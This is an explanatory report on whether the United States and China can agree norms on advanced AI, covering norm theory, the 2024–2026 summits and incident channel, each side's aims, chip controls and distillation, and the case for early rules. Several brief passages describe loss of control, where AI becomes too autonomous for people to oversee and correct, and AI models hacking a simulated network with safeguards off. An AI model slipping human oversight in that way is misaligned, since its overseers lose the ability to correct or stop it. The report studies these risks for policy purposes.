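# Norms on Advanced AI as a Subject of US-China Agreement

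## What is a norm on advanced AI, and what would it govern?

Norms on advanced AI are shared expectations about how governments should build and use the most capable AI systems, and about what they should tell each other when one goes wrong. The United States and China matter most because their companies make the leading models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They have no AI treaty with each other. Proposals from outside government go further, ranging from regular exchanges of information to a halt on the largest training runs, the computations that produce a new model.

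### Norms, treaties and promises

Political scientists generally define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", the wording Finnemore and Sikkink used in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), one of the most cited articles on the subject. "Appropriate" here means that people who hold the norm think states ought to follow it, so a breach draws disapproval as well as surprise. A state can therefore break a norm without ending it. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States in the 1990s, which kept using land mines in South Korea but also kept explaining why, as it would not have needed to do without a norm against mines.

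A norm may be written or unwritten, whereas a treaty is always written and binds states under international law, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does. A political commitment is a public promise with no legal force, such as the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. A confidence-building measure, such as the new incident channel, lowers the risk that one side misreads the other but does not limit what either may own.

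Some statements are weaker than any of these. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that neither side's policy depended on the other's. Each government already thought the restraint wise, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Because the statement required little of either government, it is poor evidence that either would keep a rule it found burdensome.

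*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) gives a reason to expect norms on advanced AI rather than binding treaties like those on nuclear weapons. It sorts earlier technologies into kinetic ones, such as aircraft and chemical agents, and non-kinetic ones, such as computer networks and the radio spectrum. Binding treaties are concentrated in the kinetic group. The non-kinetic technologies have had, at best, informal cooperation, and Dumbacher lists no international controls for military automation. She attributes this to arms control's reliance on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders can see, which software mostly lacks. The sorting is rough, because she classes autonomous weapons as kinetic but the only accord she lists for them is a political declaration. Visibility may therefore matter more than physical force. Her argument is about the likely form of an agreement, not its success,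 and she calls states' record of controlling non-kinetic technologies weak.

### How a rule works without a court

No court could make Washington or Beijing keep a promise about AI. Other pressures can still change what they do.

One is reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a government known for breaking rules loses trust and credibility abroad, and may lose standing at home too, because citizens judge their leaders partly by what other countries think of them. Leaders also want to think well of themselves. The evidence for this comes mostly from psychology experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that it is hard to apply to states.

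Reciprocity can sustain a norm even when no third party is watching. Each government follows the rule because it prefers mutual restraint to none and expects the other to abandon the rule after a breach. This works only if the other government discovers the breach soon enough for its response to matter, a condition that is hard to meet with software.

A norm can also work through domestic rules. Once a ministry has written an expectation into its manuals and training, officers follow it as routine, without thinking about the rival. The International Committee of the Red Cross worked this way after the first Geneva Convention, helping states teach the new rules of war to their soldiers and publicising violations. This route can also distort a norm, since each country interprets it through its own institutions.

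Finnemore and Sikkink arrange these pressures in a sequence they call the norm life cycle. A norm emerges when committed people persuade a few governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this for the neutrality of medics and the wounded after what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough states join, the norm reaches a tipping point and then cascades, as other governments adopt it to belong, even with no pressure at home. Finally it becomes habit, and nobody debates it. Women's suffrage took over eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach its first twenty states, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. The land mine ban spread much faster. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year. Many norms never tip, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a good theory of why or when tipping happens.

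"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" places the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states, a threshold that plainly doesn't apply to an agreement between two countries. Its idea of a "critical state", one without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose, is still relevant. For frontier models, the most capable at any given time, the United States and China are the obvious candidates. The norm against land mines spread although the United States refused to sign the treaty banning them, but it is hard to see a limit on frontier AI surviving the same refusal.

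Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that repeated joint work on technical tasks also builds trust, almost as a by-product, and that confidence-building measures and Track 2 dialogues (talks between scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments) may work the same way. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Some of that habit exists in Track 2 talks, which Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says have continued quietly for several years on subjects from loss of control to the meaning of basic terms.

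A norm's content also affects its chances of success. In the research Finnemore and Sikkink review, clear and specific norms do better than vague ones. Norms also do better if they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short, or if they extend an older rule, as the ban on chemical weapons extended a ban on poison. Richard Price, who studied that ban, doubts that content explains much, because chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states never prohibited. If the majority view is right, a rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon has advantages that a pledge to develop AI responsibly lacks.

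### AGI, superintelligence and "SI"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a similar definition but adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a rule that takes effect "when AGI arrives" applies yet. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

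The US government now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the order did not change statutes or existing contracts. It did give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Usage is still mixed, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would reserve the term for models at or near superintelligence in the older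 sense.

This makes official texts easy to misread. The White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* declares a race for "global dominance in super intelligence". Under the order's definition, that means leading in AI generally, and the same web page promotes AI lessons for schoolchildren. But a reader in Beijing could take it as a plan to build a machine that outthinks all of humanity. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, so a joint promise about "super intelligence" might cover every AI system in both countries or only systems that do not exist yet. Here the single word "superintelligence" keeps its technical sense, and "SI" is the administration's name for all AI.

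No system in December 2026 is superintelligent, and whether any counts as AGI depends on how broadly one reads "wide variety of tasks". AI systems' abilities are very uneven. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models, unaided and with safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run. Yet at Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). So "before these systems mature" means before AI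 matches people across most intellectual work, including the research that produces the next model, and before it far exceeds them, though for hacking much of that time has already passed.

### Use, building and disclosure

A rule on use governs what a government may do with an AI system it has. Examples include a ban on letting AI decide to fire a nuclear weapon and a promise to keep AI-assisted attacks away from hospitals and power grids. Governments can accept such rules without giving up any models, which makes the rules easy to sign but hard to check, since the capability for the forbidden use remains.

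Rules on building and testing apply earlier, to the companies and the chips. At the strictest end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (the number of calculations used), and outlaw research leading toward superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were running. The United States already has a much milder rule. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a June order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to an advanced model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

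Disclosure rules govern only what one government tells the other. Brookings outlines a standing dialogue with regular updates, perhaps with a commitment to call if something urgent happens between meetings. US and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A phone call might settle that question in time. But the caller would have to admit a failure to a rival, and private companies run most of the systems, so the government might learn of the failure late.

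Proposals often mix these. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests giving defenders time to catch up when a new model crosses a defined capability threshold above the current state of the art. This rule governs what happens once a model exists, but it also requires disclosure, because the other side has to know that somebody has crossed the threshold.

### Why cyberspace comes first, and what it leaves out

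The first principle on the same essay's list covers civilian infrastructure. Washington would restate its red lines against Chinese targeting and commit to refrain from the same. This is a good place to start because the danger is current and seems to have prompted officials to talk. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, appears to have scared the Trump administration into opening a dialogue with China. Negotiators can also borrow language from the 2015 pledge and from United Nations expert reports on state conduct online. And the harm is easy to picture, since hackers have already hit American pipelines and water plants.

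A promise about hacking covers only some of the ways advanced AI could harm the two countries. It may protect command networks from intrusion, but each government could still put AI in its own networks. Dumbacher warns that using AI to analyze early-warning data could set off a nuclear crisis without an attack, because officials could not see how the system had reached its conclusion.

A pledge not to attack also doesn't cover accidents, because it governs what leaders intend, and nobody intends to lose control of a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes loss of control as the risk that AI becomes too autonomous and capable for people to reliably oversee and correct. Nor does the pledge cover misuse by third parties, who haven't promised anything. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, lists among the dangers individuals with a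 greater ability to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That danger could grow even if the two governments kept every promise about hacking each other.

The country that reaches AGI first might also dominate the other without breaking into any network. CNAS describes several routes, including faster economic growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities. It adds that none is automatic, because a state would still have to turn the technology into power without sacrificing too much. A trailing government still has reason to worry, and a cyber pledge does not ease that worry.

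A norm could also govern the pace of development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Restraint in cyberspace would limit how the two governments use their existing models, but both could still build stronger ones as fast as they liked.

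## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and what does each want?

Washington and Beijing have promised to hold talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says their leaders have also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. None of these promises is legally binding, and nothing agreed so far would slow either country's AI companies. Both governments published the first two promises in nearly the same words, but neither of Chinese state media's accounts of the leaders' latest meeting mentions the third.

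### Geneva, Lima and Busan

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, while Yang Tao, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The White House said afterwards that its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table". It produced no joint statement, shared project or rules.

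That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* recorded. The talks had not taken place when Joe Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima in November 2024. In the White House's wording, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. China's summary of the meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons, so each government can cite the other's account. Because the nuclear statement concerns one specific decision, it is the clearest statement the two countries have put on record about AI and weapons. However, the agreement is only political, with no inspections or penalties, and the commitment to human control covers only nuclear use.

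Donald Trump and Xi discussed trade at their first meeting of Trump's second term, in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients, drop export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chip makers. Xi named AI among several fields where cooperation looked promising, but the leaders announced no agreement on it. The AI talks later grew out of the Busan deal, which covered semiconductors and critical minerals as well as tariffs and drugs.

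### From Mythos to the Washington summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal had reported by 6 May that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue with Bessent in charge. The timing is consistent with the view that Mythos frightened the administration into talking, but Trump's trip to Beijing had been in preparation since Busan, and AI might have reached the agenda anyway.

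Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants. An agreement to hold talks is about the weakest commitment two governments can make, but it was a change after two years without a second round of talks.

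The American and Chinese accounts of the Beijing summit differed. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared them in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. Publicly, Washington focused on deals and Beijing on a doctrine. The accounts also differed on harder subjects. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

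Over the summer, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to dominate Xi's return visit in September. It also reported that commentators in Chinese state media attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the race. As evidence, they cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

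Just before that visit, the two countries held AI talks in the United States alongside the eighth round of trade consultations. These were the first AI talks of Trump's second term that China's Commerce Ministry has acknowledged. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language that conveys very little. A ministry spokesman confirmed on 24 September that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

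This arrangement ended the mismatch at Geneva because both governments now sent their senior economic negotiators, who have far more authority than the officials of 2024. But a Treasury Secretary has no say over military doctrine and doesn't run an AI testing laboratory. AI also became one item in a negotiation over tariffs, so it is discussed regularly, but any trade dispute can disrupt those discussions.

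### The September texts, line by line

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council and Foreign Ministry published their list of outcomes the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI paragraph from each government, and China's paragraph also appears in full in the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

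| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
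| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The two paragraphs make their points in the same order and mostly in the same words, so diplomats almost certainly negotiated them together. That makes them better evidence of an agreement than the accounts of May. Two of the differences are slight. One version says the countries "established" a dialogue, while the other says they "agree on" establishing it, which could mean that it still needs setting up, but both governments had just held a round. The American version is also looser about the date. "By November" could mean before the month began or before it ended, and Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian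 state outlet, translated it as "before November".

The first agreement on AI that the White House reported was that the leaders would call it "super intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). None of the eight items on Beijing's list includes this agreement, and the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

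Both documents list outcomes of a state visit, and neither creates a legal obligation. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. Under a separate item, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so the AI channel and the military one are different projects. Neither text specifies what the AI channel would carry. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later these details were still missing, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

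### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He did not mention a rule for armed forces in the speech.

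On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that no SI system should act autonomously in major military actions. He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip to China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described the understanding differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

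These are different rules. The first covers every military decision in which AI plays the deciding part, including a drone's choice of target. The second covers only the launch of major operations, which no government is likely to hand to a machine soon. Bessent also did not explain what being "involved" means, and a human can be involved in a decision without making it. There is no agreed text to interpret, only two versions of an official's recollection on television.

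In Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer version in Chinese, includes the same sentence. Neither version mentions military decisions. Both attribute the statement about human control to Xi, but report other points, such as a plan of action for the relationship, as agreed by the two sides. Xinhua does not describe the plan's contents, so it may or may not cover AI.

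In the longer version, Beijing also keeps each leader's own term for the technology. It describes Trump as proposing more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), the new American term, while Xi, a few lines earlier, speaks of "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

There is reason to be cautious about Bessent's account, because in May the White House reported agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. But Beijing later supported the claim about Iran. The third item on its September list is that both leaders agree Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. An American claim can therefore be roughly right even before Chinese statements support it. Bessent's version is also consistent with Xi's general statements about human control and with the Lima statement, so it is quite plausible that Xi agreed to something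 like it in the meeting. But until Beijing says so in public, Washington would have trouble accusing it of breaking the promise, and Chinese officers have no published wording to put into their manuals.

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. According to EconoTimes, it was still pending on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen nor the reports of Bessent's interview mention a separate session. The governments may have counted the summit itself as the round, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described in advance as the setting for a new dialogue. If so, experts from the two sides have probably spent very little time together.

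Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to focus on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has announced that AI will be on the agenda. According to Stan, the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI in Miami would therefore have to come from the leaders' private meeting.

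### What Washington wants

Trump's first aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI. After agreeing to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. He had earlier dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. Chinese state-backed media, in turn, described warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as fearmongering designed to help the United States, ChinaTechNews reported. Amodei had called for regulation of frontier AI and said it would need Chinese cooperation. The leaders of both countries rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development.

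Bessent wants more from China than Trump's remarks suggest, but his requests would require the United States to give up little. A warning channel would not reduce US capabilities, and exchanging methods for testing models before release might raise standards at Chinese companies, whose mistakes could reach American networks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also told Al Jazeera, in an interview reprinted by ChinaTechNews, that creating channels of communication on AI was one of the main challenges for the two countries.

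In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. By that reasoning, an agreement to slow down would make Americans less safe even if China complied. This position is compatible with rules about warning and use, but hardly with rules about the pace of development.

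The administration also opposes anything multilateral. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. His position would rule out an inspectorate with its own powers, but would allow an agreement between two governments that either could leave.

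### What Beijing wants

Xi gave his fullest account of his position at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries compete but should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed continuing the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, working together to prevent its misuse, and keeping it under human control. Trump's reply, also carried by Sputnik, was warm and general. He said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

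The phrase about guarding against each other comes closest to a demand in these remarks, and it fairly clearly refers to American controls on chips and investment. Beijing has tied its AI diplomacy to a broader vision of the relationship, in which Washington treats China as an equal. The American formula in May was "fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese formula was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xi said in Shenzhen that this gave the relationship new meaning. Bessent's version, in his November speech, was "balance and reciprocity". An AI norm may matter to Beijing partly because it would show that the two powers manage such issues together.

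Beijing also wants a wider forum than Washington does. Asked on 28 September whether US-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said that China supports the United Nations as "the main channel", with talks between the two governments alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This position appeals to the developing countries that China has been courting, but Kratsios's objection applies to it. The disagreement need not block a bilateral norm, but it would complicate extending one to other countries later.

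Chinese officials repeat the theme of human control more than any other. A speech published by Fudan University quotes Xi's demand that people "ensure that AI remains under human control at all times" and, in the same passage, calls development and security two wings of a bird. The principle of human control is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a power grid or a missile. Washington can therefore endorse it easily, but agreement on the wording is little guide to which systems either country would restrain.

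It is less certain how far Beijing is pursuing AGI at all. Official plans focus mainly on spreading existing AI through the economy. The Fudan speech describes the goal as a fully "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of 90% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2030. A country could meet these goals without building a system that matches people at everything. But the Politburo said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, though it can also mean general-purpose AI. China's leading companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence.

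The simplest reading is that the companies are trying to build AGI while the state backs them for more ordinary reasons. The state's motives could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to think that AGI would settle the balance of power. In negotiations, a government that cares mainly about AI adoption gives up less by accepting limits on the most extreme systems, but it also has less reason to make concessions elsewhere to get them. It may also see American proposals on superintelligence as an attempt to regulate a race it has not entered.

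Cooperation on AI depends on the rest of the US-China relationship. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he asked for coordination on AI and also told him to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the new tone will last, which is that it depends on the Trump administration staying pragmatic.

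### What should the talks produce?

American analysts disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want the two governments to exchange best practices without trying to agree on shared norms. Paul Triolo favors red lines and crisis management. Chris McGuire would judge the dialogue by whether it produces limits that both countries accept on their own actions.

An exchange of best practices is the easiest to begin because it needs no common definition of AGI, no inspectors, and no concession that either president would have to defend at home. Engineers who compare how they test models for dangerous abilities may also learn something useful, even if their governments distrust each other. But an exchange creates no obligations. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better safety test and chose not to run it, Washington would have no ground for complaint. An exchange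 might still help the two governments agree on norms later, since negotiators cannot write a rule about dangerous capabilities until both countries can measure them in similar ways.

Red lines would create expectations that a government could be seen to violate. They suit situations where one catastrophic act matters more than gradual progress, and officials can combine them with crisis procedures. Some Chinese scholars make similar arguments. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to identify red lines that both can accept. Tsinghua CISS argues for crisis communication because, when mistrust runs this deep, one government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Red lines are hard to word because each side can claim to comply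 with a vague one, but making it more precise may exempt anything it doesn't name.

Mutual constraints would do the most if both countries complied, because only they would change what the two countries build or deploy. They would also require the most trust. Each government would need to know that the other was complying, and each would have to accept limits on companies it regards as national assets. Trump's reluctance about guardrails, Bessent's faith in the American lead, and Beijing's resentment of controls it already considers one-sided are all obstacles.

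Of these positions, MacCarthy and Schonander's is closest to the record so far. Bessent's November agenda included "best practices", and the September texts refer to exchanging views. The incident channel is a form of crisis management, so it partly fits Triolo's approach. The Lima statement is a red line, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen would be a second one if Beijing confirmed it. Nothing yet meets McGuire's standard. Such talks may simply begin with the less demanding steps, but exchanges do not necessarily lead to constraints. Geneva was also an exchange of views, and more than two years passed before the next round of talks.

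### Chips and distillation

The United States is trying to limit China's AI industry while negotiating with China about AI. It does this mainly by restricting access to advanced chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run frontier models. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200, which he ranks as second-tier, remained the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under license. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further. AsiaOne reported that the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power.

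The meeting went ahead regardless, so chip controls do not stop the two governments from talking, but they do affect what the talks can achieve. Chinese commentators expect Washington to keep tightening the controls, and according to Asia Times their consensus is that more curbs will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. Someone who holds that view will tend to see an American safety proposal as one more curb. If AI safety and chip licenses come up in the same trade negotiation, Beijing may be tempted to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety, and Washington may be tempted to threaten to withhold chips unless Beijing cooperates. Bessent has tried to rule out such bargaining on at least one subject, saying that competition had "nothing to do with" the understanding about military operations.

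A second dispute is over distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On 8 September, two weeks before Xi reached Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor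 among several.

If the American official is right, distillation undoes part of what the chip controls achieve, because a company that learns from a rival's finished model can skip some of the expensive research. Distillation also makes officials wary of the exchanges Bessent has proposed. Comparing notes on how to test a frontier model means discussing what such models can do and where they fail, and some of that would help a competitor. The risk seems manageable, since sharing a testing method doesn't give a competitor the millions of model outputs that distillation uses. But the administration has just accused Chinese firms of mass copying, so it will find it awkward to explain why its experts are sharing anything with them.

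The gap in computing power also affects which limits each government could accept. A cap at each country's present level would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have little reason to sign it. An equal cap high enough for China to catch up would mostly restrain American companies for years, which Trump has strongly signaled he would refuse. Chip controls make agreement harder because the better they work, the wider the gap becomes.

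## Why seek norms before the capabilities mature?

The basic reason to seek norms early is that the gap in computing power already makes a shared limit hard to design, and a breakthrough by either country could make it harder still. The case is strongest for rules that don't require forecasting what AI will be able to do, such as how to warn each other of an accident, and weakest for limits on systems that nobody can yet describe. There is also a danger of war, because a country that expects a breakthrough to leave it at its rival's mercy may attack first, and the rival's promise to behave well after the breakthrough won't reassure it.

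Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison made much of this case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They saw a narrow window because only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models. Nuclear arms control had taken decades, but they thought AI was moving too fast to wait that long, and that restraints had to come before each country built AI into its security structure. As a modest first step, they proposed that the two presidents talk privately about how each judged the risks, what he was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how he kept his country's companies from exporting dangers. Scientists from both countries would then advise them, and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow. Kissinger and Allison rejected a pause, a ban and a global regulator because they thought no great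 power would give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Three years later, the two governments have held only two confirmed rounds of official AI talks, so even modest steps take longer than this timetable allowed.

### Before anyone knows who will win

A rule that protects the loser of an AI race works like insurance, which people buy before they know whether they will need it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could commit to such a rule while either might still lose. A clear winner would have much less reason to agree. The paper also argues that if advanced AI makes the world vastly richer, a modest share of a safe outcome could be worth more than a country should expect to gain by competing for all of it.

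But the United States has more reason than China to expect to win. It leads in chips, and Bessent treats the American lead as the country's best defense. Why would the likely winner accept norms as protection against losing?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives one answer by modeling the choice between joining a treaty and racing. It sets the value of an equal treaty at 1. The value of racing rises with a state's chance of winning and how much it values winning, and falls with the risk of catastrophe. Even a state with an 80% chance of winning may do better to join. If winning is worth 1.5, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, then racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, slightly less than the treaty. Without the risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.2, and the leading state races unless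 its rival offers better terms.

Much therefore depends on what the leader believes about catastrophe. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar result with other games, in which shared risks such as misuse or misaligned AI can create conditions for cooperation. A president who calls fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" will not give such risks much weight, but he may still care about losing the lead. An essay in China Books Review proposes that Washington show restraint now in return for a promise that Beijing will do the same if a Chinese model surpasses America's. It reports that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months, which makes such a promise more than hypothetical.

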